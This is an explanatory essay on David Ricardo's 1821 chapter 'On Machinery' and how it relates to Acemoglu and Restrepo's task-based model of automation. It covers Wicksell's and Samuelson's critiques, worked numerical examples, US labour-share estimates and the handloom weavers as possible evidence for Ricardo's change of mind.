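# Ricardo's chapter on machinery and Acemoglu's task-based account of automation

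## What did Ricardo concede about machinery in 1821?

In 1821 the English political economist David Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery," to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he withdrew his long-held opinion that labour-saving machinery benefits workers as well as landlords and capitalists, and argued that a machine can put people out of work while leaving its owner no worse off. Economists have disputed the argument ever since, and Daron Acemoglu has recently brought it to a new audience. In models he built with Pascual Restrepo, automation, meaning technology that lets capital do tasks people did before, can raise output and still lower the demand for labour. In their book *Power and Progress* (2023) and related writing, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson used Ricardo's change of mind to argue that societies should steer AI toward creating work for people.

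The *Principles* appeared in three editions, in April 1817, February 1819 and May 1821, and Ricardo added the machinery chapter, number 31, in the third. Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, called it the "most revolutionary change" of that edition in his introduction, now online as Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. Ricardo had little in print to retract because, as Sraffa notes, the earlier editions did not contain his old opinion on machinery. He had expressed it in a passing remark in an 1815 essay, and when he retracted it he probably also had in mind a speech he gave in Parliament in 1819.

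In 1821 Ricardo still believed that machinery benefits landlords and capitalists, but he gave up his earlier belief that workers gain too. He had reasoned that if a new machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and the public wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that paid them would still exist, and its owner would want a return on it. Since people's appetite for clothes, furniture and other conveniences has no clear limit, the owner would hire the same amount of labour to make something else. Money wages would stay the same and goods would become cheaper, so workers would gain. Ricardo traced his mistake to the assumption that whenever a society's net income rises, its gross income rises too.

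### The £20,000 example

Ricardo's argument distinguishes fixed from circulating capital, and gross from net produce. Fixed capital is held in machines and buildings. Circulating capital is spent on supporting workers. Ricardo pictures it as a stock of food and other necessaries, which limits how many people an employer can support until the next year's output is ready. In his simplified example, gross produce is the year's output minus the upkeep of fixed capital, so it includes what supports the workers. Net produce is what remains for profit and rent after that support is subtracted.

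Ricardo imagines a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessaries. He has a capital of £20,000, with £7,000 fixed and £13,000 circulating, and the rate of profit is 10 per cent. Over the year he pays his workers £13,000, and they produce goods worth £15,000. He sets aside £13,000 of these goods for next year's wages and consumes the other £2,000.

The capitalist now has half the workers build a machine while the other half keep producing food and necessaries. Each half's output is worth £7,500.

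| | Before the machine | Year of construction | After the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at start of year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Circulating capital, paid as wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

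Nobody loses work while the machine is being built, and wages for that year are the usual £13,000. At the end of the year the capitalist is as rich as before, but £7,500 of the wealth is now a machine, which cannot feed anyone. After taking the usual £2,000, the capitalist has £5,500 left for hiring, so well over half the workforce is redundant. The old argument fails because the capital, though it still exists, is no longer in a form that can employ all the people it used to.

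From then on the remaining workers and the machine need only produce £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and leave £2,000 in profit. Gross produce has halved while net produce is unchanged. The capitalist lives on net produce, so he has no reason to mind. Ricardo asks what it matters to him whether gross produce is £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000, as long as his profit is safe. If machinery makes goods cheaper, the same £2,000 buys more of them. The workers live on the rest of the gross produce, which has fallen from £13,000 to £5,500.

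Ricardo thought the result would be the same if a clothier, rather than a farmer, adopted the machine. Continued demand for cloth would not keep as many people employed, because part of that demand came from farmers, who paid the clothier in food, and he wanted the food only to pay his workers. With fewer workers to pay, he would buy less food. Farmers would then have to move some of their capital into cloth, and the country would end up with fewer of the goods that support labour.

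Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), traced the harm to the expense of building the machine, which takes people away from producing necessaries, rather than to the machine's productive power. If the capitalist had built it out of profits, with workers who would otherwise have made things for his own enjoyment, the fund for wages would not have shrunk. Senior accepted the logic but knew of no recorded case in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's annual produce. He pointed to cotton cloth made for home use, which had risen from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28. These figures are good evidence against a fall in cotton output, but they don't show what happened to the total demand for labour.

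Ricardo had another case, which does not require output to fall. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would bring a larger return from the land if it were given to horses, and makes the exchange. The country's net revenue rises, and its gross revenue may rise too, but the demand for labour drops because horses now eat what men used to eat. Ricardo concluded that the men's condition must sink unless the extra income is large enough to employ them as well as the horses. Senior, though sceptical about machines, accepted this case and thought it was then happening in Ireland, where landlords were turning small tenancies into large farms.

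### His conclusions, and why he would not restrict machinery

Ricardo drew four conclusions:

1. Useful machinery always increases a country's net produce, measured in goods, although after a short interval it does not increase the value of that produce.
2. Net produce can rise while gross produce falls. Capitalists will adopt any machine that raises the net produce, even where it reduces the gross.
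3. The belief among workers that machinery is frequently bad for them is "not founded on prejudice and error" and agrees with correct political economy.
4. If machinery raises net produce so much that gross produce, again measured in goods, does not fall, every class gains. Workers gain from cheaper goods, from new saving, and from a greater demand for servants.

Ricardo mentions servants because he held that workers have an interest in how the rich spend their money. In his view, a landlord who buys fine furniture employs the people who make it, but if he takes the same income in food and clothing and uses these to keep servants, he employs the servants as well as the people who produce the food. Senior thought this was wrong because the landlord is only buying the servants' subsistence for them, which they could do better themselves with money wages, and because turning a craftsman into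 a footman adds nothing to the stock of goods that workers consume.

Conclusion 3 is the one that shocked Ricardo's friends. But he follows it with several qualifications, and says he hopes nobody will infer from the chapter that machinery "should not be encouraged".

To make the principle clear, Ricardo had supposed that a machine is suddenly discovered and widely used. He says such discoveries are actually gradual, and that they mostly affect where newly saved capital goes and seldom pull existing capital out of its present use. Employment collapses in his example, but in a growing economy with gradual invention, the demand for labour keeps rising as capital accumulates, only more slowly than capital does. The ratio of the increase in labour demand to the increase in capital is, in his words, "necessarily" a diminishing one, because food becomes harder to produce as population grows. Wages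 rise to cover the price of food, and machines, whose cost does not rise in the same way, become cheaper relative to labour. He therefore saw a stronger temptation to use machinery in England than in America, where food was cheap.

This last step now looks doubtful. Fiaschi and Signorino (2024), in *The Ricardian System and the Industrial Revolution*, point out that British real wages did not rise much in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, so rising wages can hardly have driven employers to adopt machines. Following the economist John Hicks, they argue instead that machines became cheaper once other machines were making them, which gave employers the same incentive to adopt them as a rise in wages would have. On their reading, Ricardo was right that the choice depends on the relative cost of machines and labour, but wrong about which cost was changing.

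Another qualification is that cheaper goods let the capitalist live as well as before while saving more of the same income. Ricardo expected these annual savings to soon create a fund much greater than the gross revenue first lost. The demand for labour would then return to its earlier level and keep growing. He doesn't say how long this would take, though the delay would matter to workers who lost their jobs in the first year.

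Ricardo's last qualification was about policy. He wrote that the use of machinery "could never be safely discouraged in a State", because if a country prevents capital from earning the most it can, the owners will take it abroad. Machinery used at home slows the growth in the demand for labour, but people are still needed to build and tend it, whereas capital that has left employs nobody in the country. A country that refuses machines while its neighbours use them may also find itself trading goods that took two days' labour for goods that took one. Ricardo evidently saw no conflict between this advice to governments and his view that workers' fear of machinery was sound economics, and both rest on a concern for the demand for labour.

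### Does the argument hold?

The most serious objection came early in the twentieth century from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. He agreed that a machine can lower wages but denied that it can lower total output under free competition. He thought Ricardo had ended his analysis too soon, because the dismissed workers look for other jobs and wages fall. The lower wage makes older methods that use more labour profitable again, and employers using those methods hire the workers.

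He gave an example of his own. Ten equal estates each employ 100 workers at 500 shillings a year and produce goods worth 100,000 shillings, which leaves each owner 50,000 after wages. One owner discovers a method that needs only 50 workers and yields 77,500, which leaves him 52,500. The dismissed workers push the general wage down to 450. At that wage, the nine estates using the old method each hire five more workers, and the estate using the new method takes five back. Every owner then makes 55,150, so none has a reason to switch methods. Total output rises from 1,000,000 shillings to 1,001,500, and all 1,000 workers have jobs, but their pay is a tenth lower.

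Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, sides with Wicksell, arguing that technical progress raises gross product, preserves jobs, and benefits everyone if it is accompanied by profit-sharing. Profit-sharing is a demanding condition. Wicksell's correction removes the fall in output but not the injury to workers, which was Ricardo's main point.

Paul Samuelson defended even Ricardo's claim that machinery can reduce total output. In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), he used an example with robots to show that Wicksell was wrong to think that total output cannot fall after a viable invention in an efficient economy, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. He also restored a premise of Ricardo's that Wicksell's calculation leaves out, that the number of workers adjusts until wages return to subsistence.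 Under that premise, the net product rises, but population falls and total wages fall by more than the net product rises, so the gross product falls.

To illustrate with Wicksell's own figures, suppose a worker's family needs 500 shillings to live. A wage of 450 then cannot last, because the population shrinks until the wage recovers. At 500 the new method is more profitable on every estate, so all ten adopt it. Output falls to 775,000 shillings, the owners' income rises to 525,000, and there is work for 500 people instead of 1,000. Wicksell anticipated this difficulty and answered that wages can stay below subsistence indefinitely where poor relief makes up the difference, as it did in much of England around 1800. Hansson (1983), in *Wicksell's Critique of Ricardo's Chapter "On Machinery"*, treats the dispute as an example of how classical and neoclassical methods differ. Their handling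 of wages supports this reading, since Ricardo takes the wage as given and lets population adjust, while Wicksell does the reverse.

It is unclear whether Ricardo's £20,000 example is consistent with his own theory, because the rate of profit stays at 10 per cent throughout. In his system, that rate depends on the cost of producing workers' necessaries on the worst land in use. A machine that made food cheaper there would raise the rate of profit, and higher profits would lead to saving, growth and new hiring. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, looked for the unstated assumptions that would keep the rate fixed and found two sets. Either the machine produces something workers do not consume, or it is useful only on better land, so that the worst land, farmed as before, still determines the rate of profit. In the second case, the capitalist adopts the machine because he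 expects extra profit from it, and competition then turns the gain into rent for the landlord. With three grades of land and suitable numbers, they reproduce Ricardo's figures exactly, including the fall from 13,000 to 5,500, which they interpret as numbers of workers.

Freni and Salvadori also show that the result depends on how the gain is used. If landlords spend their extra rent on a luxury that labour alone produces, and the machine adds at least 8,250 units of corn to the harvest, the luxury trade employs everyone the farm let go. If the machine adds less, some remain without work. Ricardo's clothier example holds strictly only if the new method is no more profitable than the old, but workers wear cloth, so a better way of making it must raise the rate of profit. Freni and Salvadori do not conclude from these conditions that the harm is rare, since the assumptions serve mainly to isolate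 it. But they stress that an example can prove only that something may happen, and that Ricardo, who wrote "often" and "may", claimed no more.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the chapter. John Ramsay McCulloch, an economist and a friend, complained to Ricardo in June 1821 that his "excess of candour" had seriously injured political economy, in a letter that Fiaschi and Signorino quote. Ricardo replied that his new conclusions were "as demonstrable as any of the truths of geometry". McCulloch and Thomas Robert Malthus thought the chapter supported working-class opposition to machinery, while John Stuart Mill and Hicks thought it answered that opposition. *Retrospectives* (Hollander 2019) attributes the split to the chapter itself, in which Ricardo announces that technical change may well hurt labour and then adds qualifications under which there is little need for concern. Readers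 who take the sudden conversion of £7,500 from wages into machinery as the normal case will side with McCulloch, while those who think most machines come gradually, out of new savings, will side with Mill. Ricardo's arithmetic cannot settle which case describes a given economy.

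## How does the task model show that automation can hurt workers, and is it Ricardo's argument?

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, reached a conclusion close to Ricardo's with a different model. In their model, production consists of tasks, single steps that either a person or capital can do, and workers are at risk when capital takes over some of them. Unlike Ricardo's account, it has no stock of food for supporting workers and no capitalist who turns that stock into a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, gave a simpler version and used a shirt as their example. The tasks include designing the shirt, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts and making the sale.

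### How the model works

The tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, so their total is always 1. People have a greater advantage over machines in tasks higher on the line. Capital, which includes software, can do any task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that capital is cheaper wherever it can do the job, so firms use it for everything up to I and hire people for the rest. Automation is a rise in I. A rise in N adds new tasks at the top, where people have the advantage. Because the line has a fixed length, a rise in N also removes old tasks at the bottom, which machines were already doing.

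Most earlier models had no tasks in them. Output depended on the amounts of capital and labour, and new technology made one or the other more productive at everything, as if there were more of it. This is a poor description of a welding robot, which doesn't make welders or existing machines any better at their work. It gives capital a job that used to belong to welders. The difference matters for the labour share, the fraction of the value of output that goes to workers:

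labour share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ)]

Here w is the wage and r the cost of using capital, each adjusted for productivity. Γ is the share of tasks that people do, also adjusted for productivity, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. A uniform improvement in capital or labour changes only r / w. Since most estimates put σ a little below 1, the exponent is close to zero and the labour share barely changes. Automation lowers Γ itself, which cuts the labour share whatever the value of σ. In the simplest case, when σ is exactly 1, the last term drops out and the labour share is N − I.

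To get from the share to the demand for labour, Acemoglu and Restrepo use an identity:

wage bill = output × labour share

The wage bill is the total pay of workers, and it can change through wages, employment or both. Automation affects it in two opposing ways. Cheaper production raises output, which increases the demand for workers in the tasks they still do. This is the productivity effect. But workers also lose tasks to capital, which lowers the labour share. This is the displacement effect, and in the model it can be larger than the productivity effect, so automation can reduce the wage bill. New tasks always increase the demand for labour because they raise both output and the labour share, the latter through what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

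### A worked example

Suppose that σ is 1, output is 100, and people do 60 per cent of the tasks.

| | N | I | Labour share (N − I) | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100 | 60.0 |
| After automation | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 105 | 56.7 |
| After new tasks | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 107 | 64.2 |

In this example, automation raises output by 5 per cent, from 100 to 105, but the wage bill falls by 5.5 per cent, from 60 to 56.7, because labour's share drops from 0.60 to 0.54. Output would have had to reach 111.1 (60 divided by 0.54) to keep the wage bill at 60. If the same gain of 5 had come from better machines in tasks that were already automated, labour's share would have stayed at 0.60 and the wage bill would have risen to 63. After the automation, new tasks bring labour's share back to 0.60, and workers end up with more than they had at the start.

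The rise in output depends on how much money the machines save. With σ at 1 and fixed amounts of capital and labour, the proportional rise is roughly the width of the newly automated range, here 0.06, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the cost by hand divided by the cost by machine. Output rises to 105 if the work costs about two and a quarter times as much by hand as by machine, and to 111 if it costs nearly six times as much. So in this example, even machines that halve the cost of the tasks they take over reduce the wage bill.

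Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but too weak to raise output much, are a greater threat to workers than "brilliant" automation. They mention automated customer service, which displaced human representatives and which people generally consider low-quality. Automation tends to raise the demand for labour when labour is scarce and expensive, because replacing it saves a lot. The same displacement saves little when labour is cheap. They think this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

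The example also depends on a fixed stock of capital. Restrepo's review *Automation* (2023) shows that if firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, automation must raise the average wage in a competitive economy. With a single kind of worker and a constant workforce, the wage bill would then end up above 60 and output above 111. The loss in the table therefore lasts only until new investment catches up. After that, a particular group of workers can still lose, but only if both conditions hold: they cannot easily move to other tasks, and the savings from automation are small.

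In the 2018 model, when automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, firms have less reason to automate further and more reason to create new tasks. Automation and the creation of new tasks can keep pace with each other in a stable long run. But Acemoglu and Restrepo find that if capital is cheap enough relative to wages, firms eventually automate every task.

Other economists doubt that automation has to lower the labour share. In *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022) model capital as improving across all tasks at once. Firms then automate more tasks, but capital also gets cheaper in the tasks it already does, and the resulting productivity gain can be large enough to keep the labour share constant. The share is certain to fall if the improvement is concentrated on tasks that were on the verge of automation, where switching to a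 machine saves almost nothing. It also always falls if structural change shifts production towards tasks that machines already do, which has the same effect as sudden leaps in what capital can do at scattered tasks that were not close to automation. This doesn't refute Acemoglu and Restrepo, who isolate the effect of a rise in I. But many inventions probably automate new tasks and improve existing machines at the same time, so machines taking over some work doesn't by itself imply a fall in the labour share.

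### Comparison with Ricardo

The same identity shows how much the task model differs from Ricardo's £20,000 example. In that example, gross produce falls by half and the workers' share of it falls from 87 to 73 per cent, leaving them with £5,500. If only their share had fallen, they would have received £11,000. Most of their loss therefore comes from the fall in output, whereas output rises in the task model.

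His other case, in which horses take over the work of farm labourers, is a better match, because the demand for labour can fall even while total revenue rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a similar historical case, the horse-powered reapers and harvesters that spread across American farms in the middle of the nineteenth century. Between about 1850 and 1870 the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Demand for labour across the whole economy still grew, because production moved into industry, where the labour share was higher and rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this rise to new factory and clerical jobs. Their figures count only wages and leave out what farmers earned from their own work, so they understate labour's share in agriculture, but the direction of change is probably right.

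Ricardo did not consider that technology might create new kinds of work. The jobs he mentioned, building and tending machines or working as servants, already existed.

The closest match to the task model is the example Wicksell used against Ricardo. Output on Wicksell's ten estates barely rises while wages fall by a tenth, which reduces the labour share from 50 per cent to about 45. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, this is a so-so technology, whose displacement effect far outweighs its productivity effect. They agree with Ricardo that machinery can injure workers, but their explanation is much closer to Wicksell's.

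| | Ricardo (1821) | Task model |
|---|---|---|
| What the new technology does | Turns funds that supported workers into a machine | Lets capital do tasks that people did |
| Total output | Can fall, while profit holds up | Rises |
| Why workers lose | Less food and other necessaries to hire them with | Fewer tasks to do, and too small a gain in output |
| What offsets the loss | Cheaper goods, new saving, more servants | Cheaper production, new investment, moves to other tasks |
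| Effect of high wages | Encourage the use of machinery | Encourage it, and increase the gain from each machine |
| Newly created kinds of work | None | Raise the demand for labour |

Saving has much the same role in both theories. In Ricardo's theory it restores the demand for labour, and in the task model the investment it funds eventually raises the average wage.

Ricardo and Acemoglu also agree that high wages encourage the use of machinery, but their accounts differ on where it would spread. Ricardo expected more of it in England than in America. The economic historian John Habakkuk argued in 1962 that the United States grew faster than Britain in the nineteenth century because its labour was scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo use their model to reinterpret his argument: scarce labour encouraged automation, and because wages were high, automation cut costs enough to bring rapid productivity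 growth and still higher wages. In Ricardo's chapter, high wages give employers a reason to buy machines but don't make the machines less harmful to workers.

The task model does draw on Ricardo, but on his theory of trade, in which countries specialise in what they are relatively best at producing. In 1977 Rudiger Dornbusch, Stanley Fischer and Paul Samuelson (who later defended Ricardo on machinery) extended that theory to a long line of goods ordered by relative cost, with a point dividing the goods one country makes from those the other makes. As Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) recount in *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu and David Autor drew on this framework in 2011 for a model of workers with different skills. In the task model, capital and people take the place of the two countries, tasks take the place of goods, and the dividing point is I.

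There is less sign that the task model draws on Ricardo's machinery chapter. *Automation and New Tasks* does not list Ricardo in its references, and it cites modern historians on the mechanisation of spinning and weaving. The 2018 paper does take up an older comparison between workers and horses, but Drozd and colleagues trace it to the twentieth-century economist Wassily Leontief, who worried that people might become redundant, as horses had. Acemoglu and Restrepo answered that people, unlike horses, create new tasks for themselves. Drozd and colleagues think that being able to move among a great many existing tasks may be enough to keep people from becoming redundant.

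### What the American data show

Acemoglu and Restrepo also used their model to explain why the demand for labour in the United States has grown more slowly since the late 1980s. They estimated how much each effect contributed to growth in the private-sector wage bill per head of population. The table gives the main results as percentages per year.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
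| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | 0.47 | 0.35 |

In the first period, displacement and reinstatement almost exactly cancelled out, and the wage bill grew about as fast as productivity. In the second, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and over thirty years the difference reduced the demand for labour by about 10 per cent. In manufacturing, displacement alone ran at about 1.1 per cent a year. But the table also shows that growth in the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points mostly because the productivity effect fell by 0.86 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that the two problems are related, because an economy that creates fewer new tasks also misses the productivity those tasks would have brought.

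Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labour share. They subtracted the change they would expect from changes in wages and the cost of capital, with σ set at 0.8, and attributed the rest to changes in tasks. They also assumed that within any five-year period an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both, so they counted an unexplained fall in the labour share as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. If an industry did both in the same period, the method understates each.

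An industry's labour share can also fall for reasons other than automation. The share at home falls when firms send labour-intensive work abroad. It also falls if firms gain the power to charge higher prices relative to their costs, or to hold wages down because workers have few other employers to choose from. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge all three. They found that offshoring was related to their estimates, but accounting for it did not change the link with automation. They left firms' power over prices and wages for later work.

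They did check their estimates against more direct measures. As expected, industries with more robots or more routine jobs showed larger shifts against labour, and industries with more new job titles showed shifts in its favour. But before adjustment for other factors, each measure explains only 8 to 18 per cent of the variation among industries. This supports the view that the unexplained changes include some automation, but other causes may account for much of them.

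Restrepo later argued against rising markups, the gap between prices and costs, as the main explanation for the fall in the American labour share, because most of the fall took place in manufacturing, where estimated markups rose least. But he also wrote that existing research could not yet clearly show whether automation has accelerated since the 1980s. The rise in displacement from 0.48 to 0.70 per cent a year is best read as an estimate that depends on the model, despite its precise figures.

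Studies of a single technology avoid some of these difficulties, because the researchers know what the machine was and when it arrived. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, whose work Restrepo reviews, studied American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. When a city switched to mechanical exchanges, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Women who already had the job were 8 percentage points less likely to be employed afterwards, and many of those who found other work earned less. The harm fell mainly on these women, since young women who came of working age later were just as likely to have a job as before.

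Findings on industrial robots are more mixed. Restrepo reports that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages in a local area by 0.8 per cent relative to other areas, and the employed share of the population by 0.4 percentage points. German regions lost a similar number of manufacturing jobs per robot, but their total employment did not fall, because young people went into business services instead.

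The most recent estimates compare groups of workers across the whole country. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 per cent of the changes in wages between groups.

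These are strong results about inequality, but they do not show that automation made workers as a whole poorer. Comparing groups cancels out any productivity gain they all shared. It also misses the effect of displaced workers competing for other people's jobs and pushing down pay in those jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore use a fuller version of the model to estimate the total effects. Restrepo cites earlier work of this kind, in which he and Acemoglu estimated that automation had raised the general level of American wages by 6 per cent since 1980. A group whose pay fell 12 per cent behind the others could still have seen its pay fall in absolute terms.

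## Did the handloom weavers change Ricardo's mind, and do they support the theory?

Acemoglu and Johnson use history to connect Ricardo's chapter to the modern theory. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new technology has often enriched a few people and left most others no better off, and that ordinary people gained only when they had enough power to change how it was used. They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. Adam Smith held a similar belief, since he expected better machinery to raise the real price of labour considerably.

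Acemoglu and Johnson give Ricardo a paragraph near the start of the book's first chapter, as a forerunner of John Maynard Keynes, who worried about "technological unemployment" in 1930. They describe Ricardo's optimism in 1819 and his new chapter of 1821, but give no reason there for the change. A year after the book, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (*Annual Review of Economics*, 2024), they argue that he was probably responding to what power looms did to the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth by hand, mostly at home. The weavers could be a good example of the theory without having influenced Ricardo, so the two claims need separate tests.

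### Spinning and weaving

The productivity bandwagon can fail because employers hire according to the marginal productivity of labour, which is what one more worker would add to output, rather than average output per worker. A mill owner who installs machines and doubles output with the same staff has doubled the average, but has no reason to hire anyone else unless that person would add something the machines do not. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use to describe the output of a whole economy, the average and marginal products always rise in proportion, but they need not do so when machines take over people's tasks.

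Cotton spinning at first supported the optimists' view. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 with the machine Samuel Crompton introduced in 1780, and 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, so many displaced spinners became weavers. The number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. By some accounts they earned 40 shillings (480 old pence, or 480d) for a four-day week in the best years, between 1780 and 1800. In the task model's terms, the productivity effect in weaving made up for the displacement in spinning.

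The power loom then automated handloom weaving, the job that had absorbed the spinners, and this time there was no similar trade for people to move into. Spinning, the work most closely tied to weaving, was already largely mechanised and needed few extra hands. Cheaper cloth freed little money for families to spend on other things, because clothing took up only about a tenth of a working-class budget. The factories needed few weavers, since by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

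Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240d in 1806 to 99d in 1820, while pay in cotton factories rose only from 121d to 124d. The cotton industry's weekly wage bill, calculated by multiplying these figures by the number of workers, fell from about £229,000 to £164,000, or by 28 per cent, even though the industry employed a third more people.

Weekly pay understates the weavers' loss, because they earned a rate per piece and worked longer as the rate fell. But much of the testimony comes from weavers who were asking Parliament for help and had a reason to exaggerate. Still, observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average across the four foods dropped from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 in 1818–25.

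### Was the power loom to blame?

The fall in pay is beyond serious doubt, but much of it came too early for the power loom to have caused it.

| | 1806 | 1813 | 1820 | 1833 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | very few | 2,400 | 14,150 | at least 100,000 |
| Weavers in factories | few | 3,000 | 11,000 | 75,000 |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 212,000 | 240,000 | 213,000 |

In the first decade of the nineteenth century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, so the 2,400 power looms in use in 1813 probably did little more than 1 per cent of the weaving. By the mid-1820s a power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms. Even at that speed, power looms would have produced less than a third of the cloth in 1820.

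By then, more than half of the fall in handloom weavers' pay from 240d to 99d had already happened. The rate for weaving muslin at Bolton, near Manchester, was falling from 1800. Average pay across the cotton industry was 150d in 1815, which implies roughly 165d for handloom weavers. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and only 27 in 1816. A few thousand power looms in the whole country can hardly explain that drop. The end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815, and the slump that followed, is a more likely cause.

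The trade was also overcrowded. Weaving was easy to learn and cost little to start, and Lancashire's growing population had few other jobs. The number of handloom weavers rose by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820, while their pay collapsed. If machines had been taking over the work, the number should have stopped growing or fallen. When more people enter a trade and can sell the extra cloth only at lower prices, the wage bill can shrink without any automation. Acemoglu and Johnson mention the easy entry and the lack of other jobs, but they still treat the power loom as central. They also quote the historian E. H. Hunt, who thought the effective mechanisation of weaving after 1820 "most decisively forced down wages". Hunt's date supports their view of machinery, but it is too late to explain a chapter that Ricardo published in May 1821.

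Power looms may still have done some harm in the late 1810s. Their number rose sixfold between 1813 and 1820, and merchants who could threaten to buy machine-made cloth could more easily cut the rates they paid handloom weavers.

The years after 1820 fit the theory much better. Handloom pay fell further, to 75d in 1830, and the number of handloom weavers dropped to 40,000 by 1850. The cotton industry employed about 371,000 people that year, almost the same as the 366,000 in 1820, although its raw cotton imports had doubled by the early 1830s. This is the displacement the task model describes, but most of it happened after Ricardo died in 1823.

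### Did other workers gain?

The weavers' losses would be weaker evidence against the productivity bandwagon if cheap cloth and high profits had raised wages elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson find little sign of this before the 1830s. Coal miners, for example, earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800.

The leading wage series for the whole economy show similar money wages, and all show stagnant real wages before 1815. Their estimates of real wages after that differ because they use different price indices. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 25 per cent using the economic historian Robert Allen's index and by 51 per cent using Gregory Clark's.

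Much of the gap comes from bread, the largest item in a working family's budget. Clark estimated its price from the price of wheat because he suspected that the quality of bread had changed. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf of legally defined quality. He attributed the difference between bread and wheat prices to cheaper milling and a reform of 1757 that ended the generous margins magistrates had allowed bakers. Acemoglu and Johnson reasonably side with Allen, since he has direct evidence of what people paid and Clark has no direct evidence that bread got worse.

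Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda (2023), who take a more positive view of wages based on Clark's prices, measured them differently, using farm wages adjusted for changes in each county's population. Acemoglu and Johnson report that on this measure real wages rose by 8 per cent between 1770 and 1833 with Allen's prices, or 13 per cent with Clark's. Both increases are small for more than sixty years. But Kelly and colleagues also found that farm wages rose in the north relative to the south between 1770 and 1860. Much of the new industry was in the north, so it may have been raising the demand for labour outside the mills.

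Handloom weavers' real pay fell sharply on either index, but it is harder to draw conclusions about other workers. War and bad harvests made food expensive, and the population was growing faster than ever before, so real wages might have stagnated even without machines. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves note that employment grew in many industries and that there was no mass unemployment. If many more people found work at about the same real wage, the country's total wage bill must have risen. Slow wage growth is good evidence against an automatic bandwagon, but it doesn't show that machinery reduced the demand for labour across the economy.

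In the book's prologue, Acemoglu and Johnson go further and write that early textile factories "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years". This is hard to reconcile with their article, where they describe the weavers' prosperity before 1800 and accept that real wages in general grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s.

### Why did Ricardo change his mind?

Acemoglu and Johnson have only circumstantial evidence that the weavers influenced Ricardo. He entered Parliament in February 1819 and joined its committee on the poor laws. The weavers' protests were then at their height, and in August cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, killing up to 18 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found a decisive moment, and write that events "likely" influenced him.

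Popular accounts leave out the doubt about whether the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. The Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of the article, says that he changed it after witnessing the weavers' collapse firsthand, and Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* gives much the same account. The article encourages this reading because it also describes him as a firsthand witness.

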